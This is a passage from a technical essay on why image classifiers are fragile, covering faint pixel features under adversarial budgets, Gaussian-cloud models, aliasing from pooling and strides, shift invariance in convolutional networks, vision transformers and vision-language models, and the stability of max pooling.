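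Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2006), in *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations*, plotted the effect of rounding near a tie. They took a grid of 256 × 256 points, spaced as finely as the number format allows, used a program to compute which side of a straight line each point lies on, and coloured the points by the answer. The plot showed irregular blocks, stray streaks and some points assigned to the wrong side, rather than the nearly straight band they expected along the line. The whole grid was less than a ten-trillionth of a unit wide, so the effect would be invisible on a plot of normal size. With Turnbull and Čevora's vectors, the ties fill whole regions instead of a line, so the same tiny errors can show up across more than half of the plot.

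If ties don't fill a region, a finite number of continuous scores can't mix densely. At the point (0.6, 0.6), for example, the closest candidate is (1/2, 1/2), at an L1 distance of 0.2, and the runners-up are at 0.333. Moving the point by an L1 distance r changes each of the four distances by at most r, so (1/2, 1/2) stays closest as long as r is below half the gap, or about 0.067. The point therefore sits inside a solid patch of colour. The same reasoning applies to any continuous scores, because a score that can't jump can't lose a clear lead immediately. If ties fill no region, every neighbourhood contains a point with an outright winner, and that point has a solid patch around it. The number of candidates has to be finite because infinitely many could have scores arbitrarily close to the winner's, leaving no gap.

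The ties also depend on the particular four vectors chosen. If (0.5, 0.51) replaced (1/2, 1/2), the new vector would win outright at (0.8, 0.9) by about 0.01, far more than any rounding error. Even a real mixture of winners would not show that a feature is fragile, because a fragile feature must first be useful for predicting labels, and the example has no labels.

Turnbull and Čevora use the figure to illustrate "entangled" features, which they define informally as features that are strongest in regions close to each other. Regions that share a border have no distance between them, so the two clean triangles of the dot product would also count as entangled. By this definition, nearly every classifier has entangled features, whether or not any of them are fragile.

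They also expect a similar effect from softmax, the final step that turns a network's totals into probabilities, as its temperature rises. Softmax divides each total by the temperature, raises e to that power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The label with the highest total always gets the highest probability, so changing the temperature cannot create new boundaries between labels. Under the usual convention, softmax also approaches an all-or-nothing choice as the temperature falls, not as it rises. With totals of 2 and 1, the first label gets 73% at a temperature of 1 and only 52% at a temperature of 10.

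### A faint edge and a strong one

Even a simple difference filter such as (−1, +1), which subtracts the left pixel from the right, can produce a fragile feature. Suppose a fine texture makes the right pixel of some pair 0.02 brighter than the left in pictures of cats (say, 0.52 and 0.50) and 0.02 darker in pictures of dogs. The filter gives +0.02 for every cat and −0.02 for every dog, so the sign of the output predicts the label perfectly.

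An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can raise the left pixel by 0.031 and lower the right one by 0.031. This reduces the response to a cat by 0.063, from +0.020 to −0.043, which reverses its sign and roughly doubles its size. Changing each pixel by 3/255 would be enough to reverse the sign. In a network that replaces negative responses with zero, the attack makes this filter output zero and the opposite filter, (+1, −1), output 0.043 instead of zero, so later layers receive the signal for an edge in the opposite direction.

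A filter can also compare two patches instead of two pixels, subtracting the average of the left patch from the average of the right one. If the averages are 0.4 and 0.6 for cats, the response is 0.2. The attacker can still change each pixel by only 0.031, which moves each average by at most 0.031, so the response falls to 0.137 at worst. To reverse it, the attacker would have to change every pixel by 0.1, or about 26 steps.

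The attacker moves the faint response and the strong one by the same amount. Averaging over a larger patch does not protect either response, because an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel in it. The strong response survives because the brightness gap is more than twice the budget. If dogs show the same gap in reverse, both features have a correlation of 1 with the label. By Goh's formula, the faint one then has a robust usefulness of about −2.1 and the strong one about 0.69.

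Patch size matters again if the budget is measured in L2. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker changing only two pixels can shift the difference between them by 0.71, enough to reverse even the gap of 0.2. The same budget can shift the difference between two patches of 100 pixels each by only 0.07. So a sharp edge between two neighbouring pixels can be robust in L∞ but fragile in L2, and the same edge extended over a larger area can be robust in both.

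### Adding up faint signals

In real photographs, a single faint difference rarely predicts the label that well, but the sum of many can. Tsipras and colleagues introduced a model in which many weak measurements predict the label together in this way, and pixel values can serve as those measurements.

Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. Each value varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the others. On average, each is 0.01 above the midpoint for cats and 0.01 below it for dogs. A shift of 0.01 is less than 3 steps out of 255, too small to see under noise twenty times as large. The classifier adds up each value's difference from the midpoint and labels the image "cat" if the sum is positive. An attacker shifts every value by 0.02 toward the other class, which is about 5 steps and well within the usual limit for such attacks.

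| Values added up | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 3,072 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Over all 3,072 values, the signal adds up to 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of values, to 55.4 × 0.2 = 11.1. The signal is then 2.8 times the noise, which gives an accuracy of 99.7%. The attacker's changes add up to 61.4, twice the signal, and turn the typical total for a cat from +30.7 into −30.7. An attacked cat has the same statistics as an unattacked dog, so each accuracy in the last column is 100% minus the one beside it.

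The weakest assumption is that the values vary independently. In a photograph, brighter light raises every pixel value together, and this shared noise doesn't cancel in a sum. If overall brightness varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the total noise per value stayed at 0.2, the accuracy of the full sum would drop from 99.7% to 69%.

A classifier can easily learn a way around this. Suppose half of the values are 0.01 brighter in cats and the other half 0.01 darker, in some scattered pattern. The classifier then adds up the first half and subtracts the second. Lighting raises both halves equally, so it cancels out, and the accuracy returns to 99.7%. The attack works as well as before, since the attacker can lower the first half and raise the second. The weights now form a huge version of the difference filter, with thousands of plus and minus signs instead of two. A pattern of scattered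 pluses and minuses is unaffected by the large, smooth variations that photographs share, which may be part of why attack patterns tend to look like noise.

The type of budget also matters. An attacker who spreads the usual L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the whole image can shift each value by only 0.009, slightly less than the 0.01 that separates cats from the midpoint. The accuracy of the sum falls to 61%, still better than chance. The difference between the budgets grows with image size, because an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every additional value by the full amount, while a fixed L2 budget spread over more values allows a smaller change to each. With four times as many values and the same faint signal in each, the sum would still be right 99.9% of the time after an L2 attack of 0.5, but almost never after an L∞ attack of 0.02.

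### Why training rewards the sum

Standard training optimizes only for accuracy. In the simplest training objective that Ilyas and colleagues consider, each feature lowers the error by its weight times its correlation with the label. A pixel value from the model above has a correlation of 0.05, so it lowers the error by 0.05 per unit of weight, even if an attacker could reverse the feature. The objective includes only the correlation on unaltered images, so any useful feature gets some weight.

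This does not explain why a classifier would rely more on thousands of faint signals than on one strong and robust one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a soft-margin support vector machine does so in their model of one strong feature and many weak measurements. Training this linear classifier penalises large weights and any image that is not on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The penalty for an image is its shortfall from that margin.

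The proof first shows that all the weak measurements get the same weight. Suppose two of them had different weights. The measurements are statistically identical, so swapping the two weights would give an equally good classifier. Because the margin penalty is bowl-shaped, averaging the two classifiers cannot increase it, and averaging strictly reduces the penalty for large weights. The unequal weights were therefore not the best choice, so the classifier uses a plain sum of the weak measurements.

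The second step compares this sum with the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues set the strength of the weak signals so that the sum, rescaled to have noise of 1, averages 4 in the direction of the correct label. A classifier that used only the sum would have an average penalty of less than 0.0004. A classifier that put most of its weight on the strong feature would do well when that feature is right, but would have an average penalty of more than 0.016 on the images where it is wrong. If the feature is wrong on at least 2.5% of images, those images alone add more than 0.025 × 0.016 = 0.0004 to the classifier's average penalty, which exceeds the penalty from using only the sum. The best classifier therefore gives the sum at least as much weight as the strong feature.

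That is enough for the sum to outweigh the strong feature on more than 99% of images, so the classifier is over 99% accurate. After an attack that shifts each weak measurement by twice its average signal, the sum outweighs the strong feature just as reliably in the wrong direction, and accuracy drops below 1%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have been robust, keeping its accuracy of up to 97.5% under the same attack. Training did not produce that classifier because using the weak measurements raises accuracy on unattacked images by a few percentage points.

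The proof requires slightly stronger signals than those in the pixel example. With 3,072 values and noise of 0.2, each value would have to shift by at least 0.0144 instead of 0.01. Tsipras and colleagues say they chose the support vector machine and the 97.5% limit for mathematical convenience, and that similar proofs would work for other common objectives, such as logistic regression.

They also looked for the effect in real images by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST, where each pixel can serve as a feature. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label. They then ranked the pixels by that correlation and trained further classifiers, without any attacks, on only the top-ranked ones. Beyond a certain point, each added batch of weaker pixels raised accuracy on ordinary images and lowered it on attacked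 ones. This matches the model's prediction, but the result comes from a very simple classifier and from images that vary far less than photographs.

Some of those weak correlations may be accidents of the training set. Tsipras and colleagues compare them to tosses of a fair coin, which almost never gives exactly as many heads as tails. With 10,000 training images, a pixel unrelated to the label will typically show a correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. That is small beside a real correlation of 0.05, but a classifier can combine many accidental correlations. If it added up 3,072 independent, useless pixels, each given a plus or minus sign to match its accidental correlation, the sum would classify about 67% of the training images correctly and 50% of new ones. The sum would be easy to reverse, but it would not be a useful fragile feature, because its agreement with the label does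 not extend beyond the training set. The weight a classifier gives to weakly correlated pixels therefore does not show whether their correlations are real or accidental.

Tsipras and colleagues also suggest that their model may explain transfer, because classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data would rely on the same weak measurements.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues model two classes as bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of data. In this model, fragility comes from the shape of the data rather than the number of signals. The clouds have the same shape, which can be wide in some directions and narrow in others, and their centres lie at opposite points, μ and −μ. The classifier estimates the centres and the shape from the data and assigns each new image to the class under which it is more likely.

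A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect of the clouds' shape. In the first direction, the class centres are at +1 and −1, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the centres are at +0.1 and −0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.05. For an attacker with an L2 budget, the first direction separates the classes ten times as well, because the centres are 2 apart there and only 0.2 apart in the second. But measured in standard deviations, the centres are 2 apart in the first direction and 4 apart in the second.

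The classifier measures in standard deviations, because they determine how likely an image is. It divides the position of each centre by the variance in that direction, which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The resulting classifier is more accurate than one that uses either direction alone, and an attack of length 0.2 ruins it:

| Directions used | Accuracy | Accuracy after an L2 attack of 0.2 |
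|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Second only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, weighted 1 to 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

A change of 0.2 is no harder for the attacker to make along the second direction than along the first, but it moves the classifier's input by 4 standard deviations along the second and only a fifth of one along the first. The position along the second direction meets the definition of a useful fragile feature, and the best classifier for unaltered images relies on it.

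The distance in standard deviations has a name, the Mahalanobis distance. Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues is about how it differs from L2 distance. They measure vulnerability by how much an attack raises the classifier's loss, which here is the squared Mahalanobis distance between an image and the centre of its own class, apart from constants. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a price C for each unit of squared L2 length, and picks the change that gains the most after paying. A high price corresponds to a small budget. The average increase in the loss is then

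tr[(I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where Σ is the matrix that describes the shape of the clouds, I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The formula is simpler taken one direction at a time. A direction in which the clouds have variance v contributes

(Cv / (Cv − 1))² − 1

To derive this, consider an image at a distance z from its centre along that direction. If the attacker moves it further out by δ, its squared Mahalanobis distance becomes (z + δ)²/v, and the attacker incurs a penalty of C·δ². The squared Mahalanobis distance minus the penalty is largest when δ = z/(Cv − 1), which multiplies the image's distance from the centre by Cv/(Cv − 1). The loss is multiplied by the square of that factor. Each direction contributes 1 to the average loss before the attack, so the increase is the squared factor minus 1.

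Suppose the price is 4 and there are two directions whose variances add up to 2:

| Variances | Increase in the loss |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.6 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.44 + 3.00 = 3.4 |
| 1.7 and 0.3 | 0.37 + 35.0 = 35.4 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the narrow direction. Widening the other direction reduces it very little, so for a fixed total variance the increase is smallest when the variances are equal, which is the second half of the theorem. When the variances are equal, the Mahalanobis distance is the L2 distance multiplied by a constant, so relative lengths are the same under both metrics. Ilyas and colleagues describe vulnerability as a misalignment between these two metrics. In the same model, they find that adversarial training makes the learned shape rounder.

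The theorem as printed mistakenly penalizes the attacker by C times the length of the change, whereas the proof uses the solution for the square of the length. The square is necessary because the loss grows with the square of the distance. If the penalty grew only in proportion to the length, a large enough change would always raise the loss by more than the penalty, and the attacker could increase the loss without limit. Even with the square, C must be large enough that Cv exceeds 1 in every direction, a condition that Ilyas and colleagues impose.

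The result only partly explains classification errors, because its formula leaves out the centres of the clouds. By this measure, two classes that almost overlap are exactly as vulnerable as two that lie far apart. This is because the attacker in the theorem makes an image untypical of its own class, which need not bring it any closer to the other one. In the two-dimensional example above, the attack caused errors because the narrow direction also separated the classes. If both centres had been at 0 in that direction, the classifier would have given it no weight, and moving an image along it would have raised the loss without causing errors.

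The other limit is that aligning the two distances doesn't remove the vulnerability, because the size of the clouds relative to the attacker's reach matters as much as their shape. With both variances at 1, the loss in the table still rises by 1.6. With both at 0.3, the distances would be just as well aligned, but the loss would rise by 70.

The 3,072 faint pixel signals fit this picture. Their noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, so the clouds are perfectly round, which is the best possible shape by Theorem 1. An L2 attack of 0.5 indeed failed to reverse the signals' sum. The mismatch is between the round clouds and the L∞ budget, whose neighbourhood is a box instead of a ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of the box are 55 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces, and the equally weighted sum of the pixels measures position along a line from the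 centre to a corner.

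## Pooling and small shifts of the image

The attacks in the previous section added a chosen pattern to the pixel values. Here, the attacker can only shift the image. Filters alone are not vulnerable to this attack. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so its responses shift with the image, and the shift can cause errors only once the network starts to discard responses.

### Stripes that vanish

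*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, has an example with eight pixels:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

Max pooling the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 in separate pairs gives 0 1 0 1, which preserves the stripes. A cyclic shift moves the row one place to the left and returns the pixel that drops off the left end at the right, giving 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the pooled row is 1 1 1 1 and the stripes disappear.

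Before pooling discards anything, the maximums over all neighbouring pairs, including the pair that wraps around the end, are

0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1

This row is the dense maximum. It moves with the image, but pooling keeps only every second number. Starting from the first number gives 0 1 0 1, and starting from the second gives 1 1 1 1. Pooling keeps one set for the original row and the other for the shifted row, so the whole difference comes from discarding the other numbers.

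The average of the pooled row is 0.5 in one position and 1 in the other, a large change for a shift too small to notice. But a fragile feature must also be useful, and how a cat's stripes line up with the pooling grid rarely has anything to do with whether the animal is a cat. If both alignments are equally common, the change is noise added to whatever the feature measures. Such noise mostly changes the answer on images where the classifier was nearly undecided, and it should correct about as many answers as it spoils. If the classifier relied on a feature that was useful only at the original alignment, the shift would spoil many more answers than it corrected. Several of the experiments below recorded both corrected and spoiled answers.

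### Aliasing and the sampling theorem

Aliasing makes wheels appear to spin backwards in films because the camera takes too few pictures per turn. It also affects waves of light and dark across an image. For example, a wave with one cycle in eight pixels and a wave with three can both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at every second pixel. After a layer with a stride of 2 discards the pixels in between, the two waves can't be told apart.

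To avoid this, the sampling frequency must be more than twice the highest frequency in the signal, according to the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem. A stride of 2 takes one sample every two pixels, so any wave that repeats every four pixels or fewer has too high a frequency.

The dense maximum above contains such waves. It is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Values at four successive positions |
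|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Wave that repeats every four pixels | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Wave that repeats every two pixels | −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| Sum | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

Sampling every second position turns the fastest wave, the finest detail in the row, into a constant of −0.25 or 0.25, depending on where the sampling starts. This constant moves the average from 0.75 to 0.5 or 1.

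Trained networks contain a lot of aliasing. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) examined the seven points where a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, discards responses. Roughly half of the frequency components there were aliased. The proportion was almost identical for images the network labelled correctly and those it got wrong, so aliasing by itself doesn't predict errors. Ribeiro and Schön also trained a smaller network to tell 400 wave patterns apart. It was right 99.2% of the time, even though more than half of its internal components were aliased. They suggest that the many parallel filters carry overlapping information, so later layers can recover what any one filter has lost.

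Exact stability becomes rarer as layers with a stride of 2 are stacked. After one such layer, shifting the image by two pixels moves the output by exactly one place, so even shifts are harmless but odd ones may not be. For the second layer's output to move by exactly one place, its input must move by two, which takes a shift of four pixels. Each further layer doubles this distance. Richard Zhang measured the effect in a VGG network with five pooling layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Outputs before the first step that discards values moved exactly with the image, and the spacing of harmless shifts then doubled at each such step. After five steps, the spacing was 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image.

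In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give the combined stride of a larger network, InceptionResNetV2, as 60, so they expect exact stability for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts. They also quote a 1992 signal-processing paper that warned against expecting a system of filters and subsampling to be unaffected by shifts.

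### Blurring before discarding

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the signal before discarding samples. Richard Zhang inserts the blur between the two steps of max pooling. With the weights 1, 2, 1, divided by 4 so that they add up to 1, the dense maximum becomes

0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75

Keeping every second number now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original row and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. The outputs differ by at most 0.25, compared with 1 before, and both rows average 0.75. The blur removes the two-pixel wave completely but only halves the four-pixel wave, which is exactly at the limit of the sampling theorem, so the two outputs still differ.

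Azulay and Weiss prove the general version of this result. If a layer's responses meet the condition of the sampling theorem, their average over the kept positions does not depend on the shift. Many networks end by averaging each feature over the whole image, so meeting the condition in the last layer would be enough to make these networks stable.

On ImageNet, Richard Zhang trained a ResNet-50 with blurs of increasing strength and checked how often it gave the same label to two randomly shifted versions of an image:

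| Blur weights | Accuracy | Same label at both shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 1, 1 | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 76.8% | 90.9% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 77.0% | 91.3% |

Consistency rose by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9. The gain in accuracy was surprising because blurring removes information. The strongest blur removed only about a fifth of the disagreements.

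The effect was much larger for the VGG network on CIFAR-10. When training included no shifted images, a seven-weight blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. When training included them, consistency was 96.6% without the blur and 98.8% with it, but the blur lowered accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%.

A network could in principle learn its own blur. Richard Zhang tested this by starting from the five-weight blur and letting training adjust the weights. Consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The training objective does not reward stability under shifts, just as it does not reward resistance to changes in pixel values.

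In some places a network cannot learn to blur. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, point to the side branches of a ResNet, which skip several layers and discard responses using filters that cover a single position. Such a filter can rescale its input but can't average neighbouring positions. The researchers added fixed blurs only where needed, immediately before the discarding step. This gave better results than Zhang's design and used fewer, smaller blurs.

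Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that a network without blurs may learn to rely on aliasing artefacts that happen to correlate with the label. This correlation could fail on images with a different resolution or compression format. An aliasing artefact would be a fragile feature if it predicted the label and a small shift of the image could reverse the artefact.

### How often one pixel changes the label

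Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel change alters the label that a network gives. They took six networks, three from each of two software libraries, and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, and made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels, then moved it by one pixel.
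- They did the same but filled the background with colours that continued the edges of the photograph.
- They left the shrunken photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

People can't see the difference within any of these pairs. The networks changed their top label at these rates:

| Change | Library | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square moved | PyTorch | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
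| Square moved | Keras | 5% | 14% | not tested |
| Photograph moved on black | PyTorch | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| Photograph moved on black | Keras | 11% | 29% | not tested |

Each pair used one fixed change rather than a search for a harmful shift, so the figures are closer to the effect of random noise than to that of an attack. Random noise in the pixel values has very little effect, even when it is as large as an attacker's change. A random one-pixel shift has a much larger effect, partly because there are so few possible shifts that a random one is often among the worst.

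All these networks had trained on randomly placed crops, which should have taught them to ignore position. Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks learned this only for pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. In ImageNet, for example, nearly all the Tibetan terriers appear in close-up with the face in the middle. Azulay and Weiss tested their argument by scoring each test image's similarity to its ten nearest training images in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical. Labels also changed more often when the photograph was shrunk to a smaller size, with about 10% changing at 220 pixels and about 30% at 100 pixels for the more modern networks.

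Networks with Zhang's blur did better, but not by much. A one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels for shrunken photographs on black, and up to 20% for the least typical crops. Azulay and Weiss blame the step after the blur, where the network replaces negative responses with zero. They illustrate this with a single bright pixel in two neighbouring positions and the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1:

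| Step | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Subtract 5, replace negatives with zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |

After the third step, both rows add up to 8, as the theory predicts. After the fourth, one adds up to 0 and the other to 1. (The paper prints 6 instead of 1 because it leaves out the subtraction, but the totals differ either way.) Cutting off the negative values creates new sharp detail that the earlier blur could not have removed. Whether this happens depends on the network's learned weights, so blurring before discarding cannot guarantee stability.

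Using a stride of 1 in every layer, so that the network never skips positions, guarantees that shifting the image doesn't change the classification. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It was about 80% accurate, as was its ordinary counterpart, and shifting a picture on a black background never changed its classification, even for picture sizes not used in training. This method takes too much computation for large images.

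### Networks that ignore cyclic shifts

Another solution, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which samples to keep based on their values. It computes both the set at even positions and the set at odd positions, then keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. In the striped row, the sets are 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1, so it keeps the second. A one-pixel shift swaps the even and odd positions, but the set of four 1s still has the larger sum, so the output stays the same.

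This works for shifts by whole pixels. A real camera can also shift the image by half a pixel, which changes the pixel values themselves. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) addresses such fractional shifts in a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them through attention. Cutting an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels amounts to filtering with a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

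Michaeli and Soudry replaced the cutting with a series of small filtering steps, each with a blur before the discarding. They chose a form of attention that compares features instead of patches. Each comparison is a sum over all positions in the image, and a cyclic shift merely reorders the terms of that sum. To deal with the sharp detail that nonlinear steps create, the network first enlarges its grid of responses, applies the nonlinear step, then blurs and shrinks the grid again. They compared this design with an ordinary transformer, XCiT-Small, and a version with adaptive sampling:

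| Network | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

The alias-free network took seven times as long to train as the ordinary one. For the last column, an attacker could pick the worst of 169 image positions, up to six pixels away in each direction. This lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 11 points. PGD within the usual pixel budget lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks to nearly zero, so most of the features they rely on seem to survive small shifts but not small changes to pixel values.

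*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) presents a newer method of discarding responses. It describes each layer's responses relative to a reference point that moves with the image, rather than a fixed grid. Networks with this method gave the same label after every cyclic shift on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of rotated handwritten digits, and were more accurate than the ordinary networks.

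### When the edge of the picture changes

Cyclic shifts simplify proofs, but cameras don't produce them. Turning a camera slightly or moving a crop window changes what appears at the edges of the image. The network therefore receives different information, and no rule for choosing which samples to keep can guarantee the same prediction.

In their study of image crops, Srivastava and colleagues call a window a "fragile recognition image" if a tiny move or shrinkage switches the network's answer between right and wrong. An answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. In the strictest version, every way of shrinking the window must switch the answer. About one in 250 windows met that test for ResNet when the window's side was 20% of the image's shorter side. Switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right were about equally common in every condition,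 as expected if the window's exact position adds noise but no information about the label.

To test larger pooling regions, Srivastava and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 12 pixels and placed them on a black background. Moving a picture by one pixel changed the label 75% of the time with small pooling regions and 10% of the time when pooling covered the whole image, mostly near the edge of the frame. For 12-pixel windows cut out of the pictures, enlarging the pooling regions in the same way reduced the share of fragile windows by only about 10%, leaving about 65% of windows fragile. Standard measures against overfitting and training on small crops also helped, but many windows remained fragile.

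People are much less sensitive to these changes. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 pairs of windows to separate groups of 20 people. One group saw the window that the network got right, and the other saw its slightly smaller neighbour. People's success rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56%. The comparison is rough because success rates and confidence are different quantities.

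One might expect the far larger training sets of later models to have solved the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, checked this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, cutting a window of 224 pixels out of an image of 256 and moving it by one pixel in each of the eight directions. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully in view. Besides the label, they looked at the list of numbers from which the network computes it, and used that list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. The table gives the share of photographs for which at least one of the eight moves changed the result:

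| Network | Label changed | Most similar picture changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 54% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images | 15% | 43% |
| DINOv2, trained on a very large unlabelled collection | 7% | 38% |
| AFC, an alias-free convolutional network | 3% | 10% |

AFC is perfectly stable under cyclic shifts and keeps much of that stability under realistic shifts. The two models with huge training sets are less stable than AFC by both measures. The second measure is harsh because a tiny change can reorder pictures when several are almost equally similar.

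Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that needs no retraining. A simple fixed formula scores every smaller window inside the image, and the network receives only the window with the highest score. The formula only has to pick the same window after a shift, not find the object, and it will do so unless the best window lies near the edge.

The chance of that can be calculated by counting window positions. An image of 224 pixels has 85 × 85 positions for a window of 140 pixels. The image and its eight versions shifted by one pixel together contain 87 × 87 positions, and all nine versions share 83 × 83 of them. If the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere, it falls in the shared part with probability (83/87)², or 91%. The result with DINOv2 was better than this estimate. At least one of the eight shifts changed the label for only about 1% of photographs, while accuracy fell from 84.1%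 to 82.4%. The guarantee weakens as shifts grow, dropping to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures also have this problem. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered yes, but when they cyclically shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no.

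Rosenfeld and colleagues then tested several models with horizontal shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, using questions with short fixed answers. For the five open models, 4% to 8% of shifts changed the answer, and 11% to 24% of images had at least one shift that changed it. The corresponding figures were 8% and 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7% and 17% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which have since been replaced by newer models.

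Unstable answers are more often wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of the questions overall, but on 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under all the visual changes, which included shifts, rotation, rescaling and overlaid text. Stability was also strongly associated with higher confidence, which supports the idea that shifts mainly change answers that were already uncertain. The butterfly question is an exception. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the probability of "yes" varied widely from one shift to the next instead of staying near one half.

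Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar rates in a later model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifts changed the answer in 6.2% of trials and for 16.8% of images. They turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. The model's internal representation of a shifted picture stayed very close to that of the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means that the two point in the same direction). Across the kinds of change Wani and colleagues tested, larger models answered more questions correctly but were no more stable than smaller ones.

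## Pooling and small changes to pixel values

Pooling may also matter when the attacker changes pixel values instead of shifting the image. Turnbull and Čevora blame max pooling for some of the resulting instability. They argue that it has the same "undifferentiability" as their L1 example, so most convolutional networks tend to have regions of high instability. The maximum is not differentiable everywhere, but that alone does not make max pooling unstable.

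### Kinks and jumps

Suppose a network pools two responses. The right one stays at 0.50 while the left one rises from 0.48 to 0.52:

| Left response | Maximum | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.50 | Right |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | Right |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | Left |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | Left |

As one input to max pooling rises while the others stay fixed, the maximum is constant until that input ties with the largest of the others, then rises with it. The slope changes from 0 to 1 at the tie, so the maximum is not differentiable there. It is still continuous, although which input is largest changes abruptly.

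The colours in Turnbull and Čevora's figure show which response is largest, but a pooling layer passes on only that response's value. If slight changes to the image keep switching which of two responses is larger, the two must be almost equal, so it hardly matters which one the layer passes on.

For a patch of any size, the maximum never changes by more than the largest change among the responses. If no response changes by more than ε, every new response is at most the old maximum plus ε, and so is the new maximum. Swapping the old and new responses shows that the maximum cannot fall by more than ε either.

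A similar limit applies to the L2 length of a change. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) notes that max pooling is not continuously differentiable but never increases this length if the patches don't overlap. If they do overlap, one response can be the maximum in several patches, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives a formula for how many. With 3 × 3 patches and a stride of 2, the most is four, so the L2 length can at most double.

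Differentiability does not guarantee that a function is stable. Multiplying a number by 100 is a smooth operation, but it makes every change 100 times as large. The filters in a deep network can also enlarge changes. The difference filter (−1, +1) can turn pixel changes of ε into a response change of 2ε, and ten such filters in a row can multiply a change by 1,024.

### Pooling with and without kinks

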